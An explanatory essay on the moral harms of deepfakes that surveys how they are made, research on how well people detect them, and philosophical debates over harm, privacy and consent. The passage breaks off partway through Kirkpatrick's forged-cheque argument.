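# The moral harms of deepfakes: sexual exploitation, blackmail, damaged reputations and threats to democracy

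## What deepfakes are and how they are made

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with machine learning, that falsely appears to record a real person. It might show a politician giving a speech he never gave, or a colleague taking part in a sexual act that never happened. Film studios produced similar illusions long before deepfakes, but at great expense and usually with the actor's agreement. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, the philosophers Rini and Cohen (2022) find deepfakes remarkable because they come close to the same effect cheaply, quickly and about as anonymously as the internet allows.

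The word "deepfake" comes from the user name of someone who called himself "deepfakes". In autumn 2017 he posted videos to the discussion site Reddit that put the faces of famous actresses on the bodies of pornographic performers. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), the name plays on "deep learning", which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and "fake". By mid-January 2018 other users had turned the method into an easy-to-use application. In February Reddit banned the forum for such videos, which had more than 90,000 subscribers.

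Rini and Cohen defined a deepfake as a recording in which one person's face or voice is mapped onto another person's body. This definition fits those first videos well, but it fits less well now that software can generate a whole scene with no second body in it. People now also apply the word to sound and still images, as Kirkpatrick (2026) notes in *Deepfakes at face value*. Activists reject the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. A better term is "non-consensual intimate image", meaning a real or fabricated nude or sexual image of a person, made or shared without that person's consent.

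### Faces, voices and whole images

To replace a face in a video, the maker needs footage of one person and pictures of another. A neural network trained on this material separates the features that identify each person from those that change with expression, angle and light. The software then draws the second person's face with the first person's expression, frame by frame, and blends it into the footage. The body, gestures and room remain as they were in the original. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, say that the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, is often used for this. Another common design, the generative adversarial network, trains two networks together. One produces pictures, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

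Voice cloning needs only a recording of the speaker. Software builds a model of the voice, which can then turn any text into speech. A variant converts one person's speech into another's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each, using a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month.

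An image model works more generally, producing a new picture to fit a description after training on enormous numbers of pictures paired with descriptions. Many current models use diffusion, which starts from random visual noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. The user can also supply a photograph and ask for the same person in another pose or place, or for a change to one part of the picture. Nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, is an abuse of this ability. Some video models make a clip from a written description alone, and others animate a still photograph.

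Making a deepfake now takes less skill and less source material than it once did. Early face-swapping required technical expertise and gave uneven results, and its first targets were film actresses, who appeared in plenty of usable footage. Ding and colleagues report that a single photograph and a few minutes are now enough for nudification, so anyone with one picture online is a possible target. Many tools for making harmful synthetic content are free or cheap, require no expertise and leave the user anonymous, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

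### What does not count

Editing without machine learning can do the same damage. In 2016 a university lecturer posted a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the governor of Jakarta, with one word removed, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran rather than his opponents' use of it. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. Rini and Cohen use the case to warn of what deepfakes might do, but it also suggests that some of what is bad about deepfakes is as old as editing. The line between deepfakes and ordinary editing is also blurred. Few people would call a portrait with smoothed skin a deepfake, but a nudified photograph plainly is one, even though most of the picture may be unaltered.

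Real footage with a false caption is not a deepfake. If someone posts film of an old riot and claims it happened last night, the claim is false, but the people in the film did what it shows.

The last category close to deepfakes is invented people. Image models can draw convincing faces that belong to nobody. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates clones of a particular speaker from synthetic voices with no human counterpart. A swindler can deceive people with an invented face without taking anyone's likeness (the face, voice and other features by which others recognise a person). The distinction also matters when reading research on detection, much of which tests invented faces.

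### How well people detect fakes

People are bad at spotting fakes of someone they know, which are the closest to the cases that cause trouble. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT one photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They then adjusted the colour, brightness and blur to match the originals. Their 115 participants told real from generated images with 52 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, and caught only about a third of the fakes. Participants who knew a face well were better at accepting genuine photographs of it but, if anything, slightly worse at rejecting false ones. Another group, shown two genuine photographs alongside for comparison, reached 58 per cent accuracy.

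Cloned voices fool people about as easily. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning that some might be artificial. Listeners took a clone and its original for the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener made that mistake with two real people who had similar voices only about 11 per cent of the time, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to every pair. Another 300 listeners, asked directly whether each voice was real, recognised the clones as AI 61 per cent of the time.

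Results for video are better but vary much more. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite earlier studies with accuracies from 58 to 89 per cent, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 76 per cent overall and 72 per cent on the deepfakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used two older collections of test videos and found accuracies of 63 and 60 per cent at first viewing. They told participants the right answer after every clip and then showed them the same clips again, but accuracy rose only to 68 per cent.

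Fewer studies have tested whether people can spot video from newer models, and most of them used scenes without a known person. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from recent models. The viewers were right 62.5 per cent of the time. In a smaller experiment by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, 87 viewers identified 43 per cent of clips made from text alone but 79 per cent of clips made by animating a still image. The two sorts of clip came from different models, so the animated ones may have been easier to spot because their model was weaker. The higher figure is therefore limited evidence that people would spot a deepfake of a private person, which would usually start from a photograph.

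*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people detect deepfakes at chance level across audio, images, text and video. That description is a little harsh, because it partly reflects how much the studies disagree. For audio, the pooled accuracy was 62 per cent, with an interval from 38 to 83.

Newer generators do not always produce more convincing fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on invented faces. Shown one image at a time, people were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from a generator published in 2020, and 75 to 82 per cent of the time when they came from GPT-5, whose faces often looked too perfect. Short lessons on what to look for helped in most conditions, and there was no significant decline in a test five months later. Yet participants in an experiment by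 Kramer and colleagues caught only about a fifth of the invented faces made with an earlier ChatGPT model. The most likely explanation is that Kramer's team had adjusted its pictures to match real snapshots, while Guo's team used its pictures as generated.

Software is not a reliable substitute for human viewers in detecting deepfakes. Automatic detectors had scored between 87.5 and 97.5 per cent on one of the video collections that Hashmi and colleagues used. But in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 95 detectors and 200 people on everyday scenes filmed with mobile phones. The detectors scored 54 per cent and the people scored 78 per cent.

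People also misjudge how well they can spot deepfakes. Participants in Hashmi's experiment rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy. Those in Xue's predicted their average score almost exactly but overestimated how they ranked against other people. The ones who were overconfident about particular clips were also more willing to share them.

### Harm and wrong

Deepfakes raise moral problems beyond deceiving viewers. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can hurt the person it depicts even if nobody believes it, for instance by forcing them to deny it publicly. Others think a deepfake can be objectionable even if it hurts nobody.

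A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as health, income, relationships or reputation. A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, whether or not it leaves the other person worse off. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a baker who loses customers to a better baker is harmed, though nobody has wronged him.

The opposite case is a bare wronging, a wrong that harms nobody. Kirkpatrick gives the example of a trespasser. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your house while you are away, sits in a chair for an hour and leaves without damaging anything, and you never find out. Most people would still say that he wronged you, because you had the right to decide who came in.

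Now suppose the stranger came in to escape a blizzard that would have killed him. There was still a moral reason not to enter without permission, but the danger outweighed it. Philosophers call an act a pro tanto wrong if there is always a moral reason against it, even when other reasons outweigh that one. Someone who thinks every deepfake made without consent is a pro tanto wrong can therefore still allow a few, if the reasons for them are good enough.

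### Who is affected, and where the accounts differ

A deepfake most obviously affects the person it shows, but it also affects the person whose body or performance the maker used. Neither the performers in the first Reddit videos nor the actresses had agreed to the new use, and Rini and Cohen quote one retired performer who saw in it a complete lack of respect for both. When an image model generates the picture, this second person is harder to identify because the picture isn't based on a single performer. However, Ding and colleagues point out that researchers have found non-consensual intimate images in the large collections that developers use to train such models. Deepfakes also affect viewers, who may believe something false or send money to a thief, and the public, which relies on recordings to settle what happened.

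Accounts of what makes deepfakes wrong differ on whether making one is wrong if nobody but its maker sees it. Kirkpatrick discusses a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman in which a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from pictures she has posted online, and the technology guarantees that nobody else, including her, will ever see it or know of it. If deepfakes are wrong only because they cause harm, it is hard to say what she could complain of. Kirkpatrick believes the man wronged her all the same, but concedes that intuitions here are weaker than in the case of trespass, and that some people see little more than a sexual fantasy aided by technology.

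They also disagree about whether a label fixes the problem. A clearly labelled deepfake that teaches an audience how such fakes work need not harm the person in it, and Kirkpatrick grants that a harm-based account explains well why it may be acceptable. But viewers can miss the label. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The last line said that the video was fake, but some commenters still thought it was real. A label also addresses only deception, so a woman in a sexual deepfake may be no less humiliated when a caption identifies the video as fake.

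The remaining dispute is whether deepfakes do more damage to individuals or to public life. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron listed dangers to both, from blackmail to distorted elections. In 2018, the VICE reporter who had first covered the Reddit videos complained that the media had focused on possible political hoaxes and lost sight of the women already harmed. By a 2019 count, 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

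## The view that deepfakes are wrong because of the harm they cause

The simplest account of why deepfakes are wrong is that they hurt people. Kirkpatrick, who thinks this account is incomplete, states it as the claim that deepfakes are morally wrong when they "cause or constitute harm". A fake video causes harm if, for example, a teacher later loses her job because of it. It constitutes harm if the video is itself an injury, as some people would say a public humiliation is, whatever its consequences. The account doesn't specify which harms count or how serious they have to be. To settle those questions, philosophers usually turn to the catalogue of harms in *Deep Fakes*, which Chesney and Citron (2019) drew up as a guide for lawyers and policymakers.

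### Chesney and Citron's catalogue

The harms to individuals and organisations are of two kinds, exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means using someone's identity to take something from them or to abuse them. A blackmailer can threaten to release a fake, and the threat works even on people with nothing to hide, because they doubt they could disprove the fake quickly or widely enough. A fraudster can back up a false kidnapping claim with a fake recording of the supposed captive. Some people make sexual fakes for their own gratification and others to terrify the victim, who may feel humiliated and afraid in either case. One user of the chat service Discord said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school using about 380 photographs from her social media accounts. A fake can also show someone endorsing a product or a politician they would never support.

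Sabotage means ruining someone's prospects, for instance with a fake video of them stealing from a shop or shouting racist abuse. The video does damage by influencing other people's decisions, as when an employer finds it and has an easy reason to hire someone else, even if he is unsure it is real. Chesney and Citron imagine a rival releasing a compromising video of a young athlete just as professional teams begin choosing new players. Cautious teams pass him over, and exposing the fake later does not recover the millions he has lost. Chesney and Citron call such a moment a decisional chokepoint, a short period in which people make a choice they cannot take back. A company is vulnerable in the same way during a merger.

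Nine harms to society follow, in this order:

1. Distortion of democratic discourse: fabricated evidence keeps people arguing over basic facts, so they never get to the question of what to do.
2. Manipulation of elections: a damaging fake comes out too late for the candidate to refute it before the vote.
3. Erosion of trust in institutions: a fake of officials abusing their power finds a ready audience among people who already distrust them.
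4. Worsening of social divisions: a video of a police officer using racial slurs may bring people onto the streets when a written rumour would not.
5. Danger to public safety: a false announcement of a missile strike or an epidemic starts a panic.
6. Damage to diplomacy: a fake angers the public in one country until its government has little room to compromise.
7. Danger to national security: false footage of soldiers killing civilians provokes attacks on troops and helps the enemy recruit.
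8. Damage to journalism: editors who cannot quickly authenticate a recording hold back true stories for fear of running a false one.
9. The liar's dividend: a guilty person dismisses a genuine recording as a fake.

Much of this was a forecast. Sexual deepfakes were already circulating in 2019, but Chesney and Citron illustrated most of the harms to society with invented scenarios or older kinds of disinformation. Years later, the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* still described an abundance of literature "speculating" about what deepfakes could do to society. This reliance on speculation matters more for the harm-based view than for its rivals, because if harm is what makes a deepfake wrong, then how bad political deepfakes are depends on their actual effects on voters and institutions, which imagined cases can't establish.

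### Why judge deepfakes by harm

The harm-based account is attractive because it can distinguish grave cases from trivial ones. In 2018 a doctored picture spread online that showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. In the original picture the sheet was a shooting target. Chesney and Citron believe the fake did some harm, but that the harm was limited because the genuine image was already easy to find, journalists were paying close attention to the Parkland students, and the fakes were poor. On the harm-based account, the same lie would have been more serious without that luck because it would have done more harm. If the only test were whether González had agreed, even the worst version of this fake would be no more wrong than a fake clip of González reading out a recipe.

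On the harm view, making a labelled deepfake for teaching can be acceptable even if someone later misuses it. Suppose a lecturer makes a deepfake of a politician for a class, and someone else cuts off the label and posts the clip as real. Kirkpatrick points out that a defender of the harm view can blame the second person for distributing the edited clip without condemning the lecturer for making the original. Defenders can also weigh benefits against harms. Chesney and Citron suggest that teachers could use deepfakes to have historical figures address a class directly. A long-dead statesman cannot consent to a deepfake in which he explains his own policies to teenagers, but the harm view gives little reason to object to it.

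Harm is a useful test for lawmakers because a court can look for evidence of it, such as lost wages, medical treatment or money paid to a blackmailer. Chesney and Citron oppose an outright ban because deepfakes do serious harm "in certain contexts but not in all", and a ban would also cover routine improvements to picture quality. They consider a narrower law that would require proof of an intent to deceive and of serious harm, but worry that prosecutors might use even this selectively against parody and unpopular opinions. American constitutional law nevertheless leans towards using harm to decide which false statements the state may regulate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court concluded that falsity alone does not deprive a statement of protection, but all nine justices accepted that the state could regulate the harmful effects of false statements of fact.

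The account is plausible only if it counts risk as well as actual damage. If a man uploads a sexual deepfake of a colleague and by luck nobody opens it, he has still acted wrongly, because he exposed her to serious danger. Drunk drivers who get home safely have also acted wrongly, because they put others at risk.

### Fakes that nobody believes

Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a deepfake may keep doing damage even after everyone knows it is fake. Harris is not very worried about deception, because people judge a video partly by who sent it and can learn to ignore dubious sources. But a viewer who disbelieves a video may still come to associate the person in it with what it showed. For example, someone who has watched a realistic fake of a neighbour taking a bribe might feel slightly uneasy around him while sincerely saying that he is honest.

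Harris notes, without committing to the idea, that this state could be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls "alief", an automatic, associative response that reason does not control. A typical example is feeling afraid on a glass floor that you know is solid. If deepfakes affect people this way, correcting viewers' beliefs will not undo all the harm.

Some experimental evidence now supports this. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a week-long study that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults. Some American participants watched a fake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Some Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an anti-immigrant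 speech. Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, yet they thought less of both politicians afterwards, and opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters.

Reading a fact-check made participants believe the video even less, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. This suggests that the damage did not come only from people who half believed the video, since lowering their belief should then have undone some of it. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. But a second viewing made it worse among the Americans, so an experiment with one showing may understate the harm to someone whose acquaintances keep seeing the same video.

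In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Some participants were warned beforehand that the video was fake. Most still relied on its content when they answered questions afterwards, even after a warning. They had little other information to use, and some may have given the answers they thought the exercise required, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people find it hard to disregard a video than that it creates a lasting association.

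These findings complicate the defence of the teaching example. If a labelled fake can still lower people's opinion of the person in it, the label does not make it harmless, and the lecturer also has to consider the content. In 2018 BuzzFeed circulated a video in which Barack Obama appeared to warn viewers about deepfakes. The video taught the lesson without associating him with anything shameful. A labelled video of a politician taking a bribe would teach it just as well, but could damage the politician's reputation.

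The person depicted in a deepfake can also suffer when no one is deceived, and not only from having to issue a denial. Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, write that victims describe sexual deepfakes as feeling like "real images" that let others "see them naked", although the technology cannot reveal anyone's actual body.

### When the victim is the audience

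A deepfake usually involves a maker, a person it shows and an audience. Rini and Cohen consider what happens when the person shown is also the audience. They imagine a friend showing you a year-old video in which you are slightly drunk in your usual pub and saying terrible things about another friend. You don't remember it and would have sworn you never said those things. But it was a year ago, you had been drinking, and perhaps you have sometimes thought them, so even if you suspect a trick, you cannot be certain.

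They support this with psychological experiments that used doctored pictures and video. In one, participants chose their favourite brands and later saw altered photographs of themselves with different brands. Many then accepted those brands as their favourites. In another, people were more likely to remember breaking pencils or leaving envelopes unsealed if they had seen faked photographs of the result. In a third, participants saw faked video of themselves cheating at a gambling game. They were willing to sign confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated.

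Gaslighting is a form of manipulation that makes a person doubt their own perceptions, memories and judgement. In what Rini and Cohen call "panoptic gaslighting", someone does this by systematically altering many recordings of the victim's life. For example, recordings of last night's party and last week's dinner might each appear online with a small detail changed. No single change is worth arguing about, but after enough of them the victim stops trusting their memory at all. Some philosophers hold that remembering earlier experiences makes someone the same person over time, and on that view the abuse attacks the victim's identity. Even if that view is wrong, the abuse is harmful because people who cannot rely on their own memory have little basis for resisting what others tell them about themselves.

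Rini and Cohen present this as the most speculative of the harms they discuss, and the evidence supports their caution. The experiments changed particular memories, mostly of small things, but none weakened a person's confidence in their memory as a whole. It is also unclear whether video is especially powerful. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a study with 443 participants, homemade deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals, but were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect once the researchers had explained the deception, though a gaslighter would not explain it. These were also memories of public events, which people may hold less firmly than memories of their own lives. The danger seems possible, but the argument for it relies on extrapolating from much milder cases.

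### A fake that only its maker sees

All the harms above require someone other than the maker to see the fake, or at least hear of it. In Öhman's case of the private sexual deepfake, nobody else ever does, so the woman feels no distress, keeps her job and is not blackmailed.

Harms to other people cannot explain why the woman depicted in a deepfake has a complaint of her own. For example, one familiar objection to violent pornography is that it encourages viewers to tolerate violence against women. Benn (2025) observes in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* that this objection does not depend on any particular connection between the image and a real person, so it would apply equally to a picture of an invented woman.

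A defender of the harm view can reply that no real file is as secure as Öhman's. Thieves take phones, hackers break into accounts, and a man may show a friend something he meant to keep private. The Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma* argues that a defence of private use works only if the images stay contained, and that users' promises would not ensure this. Restricting what the software can generate may be the only effective protection. The risk of leaks seems a good reason for rules against making sexual deepfakes, but it is a less convincing explanation of why making them is wrong, because the wrong would then shrink with every improvement in security. A man who encrypted the file would have done much less wrong, and one who watched it once and deleted it would have done almost none, yet encryption is unlikely to reassure someone who objects to the private fake.

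A subtler version of this reply is that people formed their moral reactions in a world where secrets get out, so they may be reacting to the usual danger when they hear Öhman's story, despite his assurance that there is none. This is difficult to rule out, but the same reasoning would also explain away people's much firmer intuitions about the harmless trespass.

A deepfake may also cause harm by changing the man who makes it. Harris thinks this may partly explain why a private deepfake is worse than a sexual fantasy. The maker knows the video is false, but watching it may strengthen his association of the woman with what it shows, and video plausibly does this more powerfully than imagination. If she works with him, it could affect how he speaks to her or whether he takes her seriously in a meeting. This harm probably occurs in many real cases, since people do make deepfakes of classmates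 and colleagues, but it does not explain what is wrong with making one of a stranger. Kirkpatrick notes that the man in the example need never meet the woman, and imagines a program that picks photographs at random, so that he never even learns whose face it used. Harris also suggests that an association might wrong a person regardless of its consequences. That may be true, but it would not explain the wrong in terms of harm.

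The most promising reply is that people can suffer harms they never feel. Kirkpatrick concludes rather quickly that the woman is unharmed because the deepfake has no "tangible" effect on her welfare, but not every theory of welfare requires one. If a person's life goes well only when she feels good, then a deepfake kept secret from her cannot harm her. But on a desire theory, her life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants, whether or not she finds out. For example, a woman who wants above all to have real friends might die happy, never learning that the people around her despised her. Many would say that her life went worse than she thought. The same could be true on an objective-list theory, on which some things are good for people regardless of what they feel or want, if the list includes the respect of others. On either theory, the private deepfake can count as harming the woman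 in it.

The desire theory rescues the account but creates new problems. No court can measure a harm that leaves no trace in the victim's life, so judging by harm loses its practical advantage in these cases. The theory also makes the wrong depend on what the victim happens to want. A woman who didn't care what strangers did with her pictures would have no complaint, while one who strongly wished that nobody would fantasise about her would have a complaint against people who had only daydreamed. One could count only desires about matters that are hers to decide. But then the harm depends on her right to decide, and that right explains why the act is wrong.

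If none of these replies works, a defender of the harm view can still accept that the man with the private fake has wronged nobody, even if his hobby is unpleasant. Kirkpatrick concedes that argument cannot settle this disagreement, which he calls a "genuine intuition stalemate". The role of consent is harder to dismiss, because it matters in ordinary cases too. Suppose an actress agrees to a deepfake that then damages her career. She is worse off, but a maker who kept to the agreement has not wronged her. A defender of the harm view can add that harm is wrong only when the victim has not consented, but must then explain why consent makes such a difference when the damage is the same.

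It also has trouble explaining a victim's reaction when she finds out. Suppose the woman in the private deepfake discovers it ten years later and is horrified. Her distress is a harm. But if you asked her what she was distressed about, she would say it was how he had used her ten years ago, when she felt nothing.

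## The view that making a deepfake without consent is already a wrong

A woman horrified that a man made a deepfake from her picture ten years ago seems to be objecting to the making of it, not to its consequences. Several philosophers think her complaint is justified. To defend it, they have to explain what the man did to her by making the deepfake that he would not have done by imagining the same scene.

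### The deepfake and the fantasy

Öhman posed the problem in 2020 with his case of a sexual deepfake that nobody but its maker can ever see or discover. He built it from three claims, each of which looks true:

1. It is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally not wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. If nobody else can ever see or learn of the deepfake, it does not differ from a fantasy in any way that matters morally.

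They cannot all be true, because if the hidden deepfake is morally just like the fantasy, either both are wrong or neither is. Öhman called this the pervert's dilemma. Anyone who wants to condemn the deepfake but not the fantasy, which is something most people engage in, has to find a moral difference between them, and the obvious differences don't help. A deepfake takes more work, but a daydream isn't worse for being elaborate, and software has reduced the work to a few clicks. A deepfake exists as a file, but that seems to matter mainly because people can share files, and nobody can share this one. Both the deepfake and the fantasy may start from pictures that the woman herself made public.

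Öhman's own answer was that sexual deepfakes, unlike fantasies, help to keep women subordinate. This is a complaint on behalf of women in general, and the philosophers who followed him mostly looked for one that the woman depicted could make on her own behalf.

### Privacy and defamation

Benn concludes that a sexual deepfake only simulates a violation of privacy. Victims often say that they feel exposed, so privacy is a natural first explanation of why deepfakes are wrong. But unlike a leaked nude photograph, which shows what a person looks like undressed, a nudified holiday snapshot reveals nothing. The original picture was public and had no sexual content, and the sexual content added to it is not a fact about anybody.

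Kirkpatrick reaches a similar conclusion by going through the four kinds of privacy violation that the American legal scholar William Prosser distinguished in 1960: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicising embarrassing private facts, showing someone to the public in a false light, and appropriating someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage. The man in Öhman's case does not intrude on the woman or publicise anything, but appropriation is harder to dismiss. Kirkpatrick doubts that it covers deepfakes in general, because many makers want only to harass someone or amuse people. But Öhman's man plainly gets something out of using the woman's likeness, so the description fits him rather well. Appropriation is an odd sort of privacy violation, though, because it has nothing to do with secrets, and treating it as the wrong here comes close to the view that Kirkpatrick himself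 defends.

Benn also thinks that consent is more basic than privacy, since a lack of consent turns a loss of privacy into a violation. A patient who undresses for a doctor has less privacy than before, but the doctor has not violated it, because the patient agreed.

Defamation doesn't explain why making a sexual deepfake without consent is wrong either. A defamatory lie makes its victim look depraved or ridiculous, and Benn points out that a sexual deepfake of a child does neither. Anyone who thinks less of a child for appearing as the victim of abuse is mistaken about the child. People might ridicule the child anyway, but making the image would surely be wrong even if they didn't. Defamation also can't explain what is wrong with a deepfake of an adult having the sort of sex that nobody around her disapproves of.

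### A right over how one appears

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not inherently wrong. The technology is most useful when the person shown is unable or unwilling to appear. It can restore the voice of someone who has lost it to illness. It can also put an unwilling person into any scene the maker likes, which violates Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means to someone else's ends. Software for producing false recordings of real people deserves more suspicion from the start than a chainsaw, which can also do great harm but has an innocent main purpose.

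She proposes three tests for judging a particular deepfake:

- whether the person shown would object to the way it represents them
- whether it deceives viewers
- what its maker intended

The intention behind a deepfake can be enough to make it wrong. Suppose an extremist politician's staff order a fake recording in which he insults a minority, hoping that ethnic tension will win him votes. They announce that it is fake so that he can disown the words. He has consented and the recording deceives nobody, but it is still wrong to make it.

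The test of objection matters most, and de Ruiter bases it on what she calls a right to digital self-representation. Kant explains why a person's wishes matter, but not why faking her face is worse than ignoring her wishes in some other way. To explain that, de Ruiter draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we are our bodies rather than merely having them. Others recognise us by our faces and voices, and who we are depends partly on how they respond to us. De Ruiter finds support in interviews with women who had discovered sexual deepfakes of themselves. One described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!", which nobody feels the need to say about a picture of a stranger.

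The right lets people object to realistic footage that manipulates their face or voice to present them in ways they would reject, but it does not let them dictate everything that others show or say about them. Even this limited right may be too broad. Most politicians would reject a deepfake that mocked them, however clearly labelled, and de Ruiter gives no rule for deciding when such an objection should count.

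Her reasoning also fits Öhman's case poorly. She believes that a sexual deepfake wrongs the woman in it even if that woman is the only person who sees it, but in Öhman's case the woman never sees it. The woman would object if she knew, so the deepfake fails the test of objection. Yet a hidden file cannot change how other people see her or how she sees herself, and it is unclear how it affects her identity.

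In 2023 the philosophers Story and Jenkins argued that sharing a sexual deepfake of a living person without consent is always a pro tanto wrong, but that making one for private use may not be inherently wrong. They start from people's interest in managing their own relationships. You may show a friend a side of yourself that you keep from your employer, and it would be hard to have either relationship as you want it if someone else decided what each of them saw. From this interest, Story and Jenkins infer a right not to have others tamper with your social identity, which is roughly who you are to other people. Someone who deliberately spreads a false picture of you violates that right, and a deepfake does this more effectively than a written story because people find it harder to doubt what they seem to be seeing.

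Tampering, as Story and Jenkins use the term, has to be intentional. A man with a private deepfake of a woman may start treating her differently, but so may a man who fantasizes about her, and neither is necessarily trying to change who she is to anyone. Story and Jenkins therefore find the private deepfake worrying but don't conclude that it is inherently wrong. This resolves Öhman's dilemma, but only by giving up the intuition behind it that private deepfakes are inherently wrong.

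Story and Jenkins's account does better with trivial deepfakes. In one, Jim Carrey's face replaces Tobey Maguire's in a dull scene from the 2002 film *Spider-Man*. Carrey presumably did not consent, but Story and Jenkins see nothing wrong with the clip because it doesn't change how people regard him in any way that matters.

### Consent to images of oneself

Benn thinks the wrong lies in producing the image, whoever sees it. She starts with ordinary photographs, where it can be permissible to do something but impermissible to record it, or the other way round. A witness may give evidence in a British courtroom, but nobody may photograph her doing so, while a reporter may well be right to photograph a war crime. If a landlord hides a camera in a holiday flat and films a couple having sex, he wrongs them even though they consented to the sex. Making a sexual image therefore requires separate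 consent.

To extend this to deepfakes, we need an account of what makes an image an image *of* someone. One connection is that people can recognise the person in it, but resemblance is not enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand looks, by chance, like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it has not drawn a picture of him. Resemblance is not necessary either, since a blurred photograph of your feet is a photograph of you even if you could not identify it yourself. The photograph has what Benn calls a material connection to you, because it records light from your body. This connection would explain why, as the critic Susan Sontag suggested, people would rather have a barely legible photograph of Shakespeare than a magnificent painting of him.

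An altered photograph is still connected to the person who posed for it. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and phones can now apply a filter before they take the picture, but the results are still photographs of the people who posed. At some point, though, the connection becomes too weak to matter. If someone takes a single pixel from your photograph to set the skin colour of a figure in a sexual image, he probably doesn't need your consent. Benn does not say exactly where that point is, but an ordinary nudified photograph is well short of it.

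Benn argues that a photograph that needed no special consent can need it after being altered, because the alteration can turn it into pornography. Benn borrows from the philosopher Michael Rea the idea that whether a picture is pornography depends on how its audience is likely to use it. On this view, the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. Adding sexual content to a snapshot turns it into pornography, and so does posting a beach photograph on a hardcore website. Either way, someone has made pornography of the woman in the picture, which requires her consent. Accepting a website's terms and conditions does not count as consent, because hardly anyone understands those terms or can realistically refuse them. Benn also doubts that anyone can give open-ended consent to sexual images.

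This lets Benn answer Öhman, since the man with the fantasy has made no image. It also allows for harmless deepfakes, because only some uses of a picture require consent. Besides pornography, she mentions advertisements and fake political speeches.

But a lack of consent cannot be the whole explanation, as Räsänen (2026) shows in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* by comparing a real case with an imagined one. In 2024 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was seeking €100,000 in damages over online sexual deepfakes of her. If the makers had instead shown her eating an apple, she would not have consented to that either, yet nearly everyone would think the sexual videos much worse, so something about sex must make the difference. Räsänen argues that this is awkward for people who see nothing wrong with selling sexual videos of oneself on a site such as OnlyFans, because they often say that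 sex is no big deal. If they are right, it is hard to see why a sexual deepfake should be worse than one of someone eating an apple.

Räsänen is right that Benn assumes, without explanation, that sexual images create a special demand for consent. The charge of inconsistency is less convincing, because it can be especially important to let people make a choice for themselves even if there is no single right way to make it. Most people see nothing seriously wrong with marrying on a whim, but still think that forcing someone to marry is far worse than forcing them to have lunch. Someone who thinks of sex in the same way can consistently accept OnlyFans and condemn sexual deepfakes more strongly than other kinds.

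### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick looks for a wrong that sexual and non-sexual deepfakes can share. He draws on the philosopher David Owens, who holds that people have an interest in deciding what others may do, apart from any benefit it brings them. Suppose a friend promises never to photograph you, then secretly does, and nobody finds out. You are no worse off, but she has overridden a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick thinks people have the same authority over their likeness, particularly over whether someone may use it to generate performances they never gave. He calls the violation of this authority "algorithmic conscription".

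His main example is a forged cheque. You owe a man £50 and intend to pay him. Before you do, he steals your chequebook, forges your signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. He has received only what you owed him, but he has still wronged you, because the payment was yours to authorise.

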